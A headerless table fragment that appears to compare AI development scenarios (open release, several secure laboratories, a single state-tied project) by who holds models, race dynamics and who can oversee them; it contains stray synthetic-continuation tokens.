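| The developer publishes it | Anyone with enough chips | Followers can match that model, but the developer may keep a better one | Researchers can study the model, but nobody can recall it |
| Several laboratories keep their models secure | A few companies, with some government oversight | Losing costs a rival state more, but a clear leader has more time | Competitors, customers and regulators |
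| One project keeps its model secure | One organisation, closely tied to its government | No race at home, but rival states may speed up or attempt sabotage | Courts, legislators and auditors, if the project's rules give them access |
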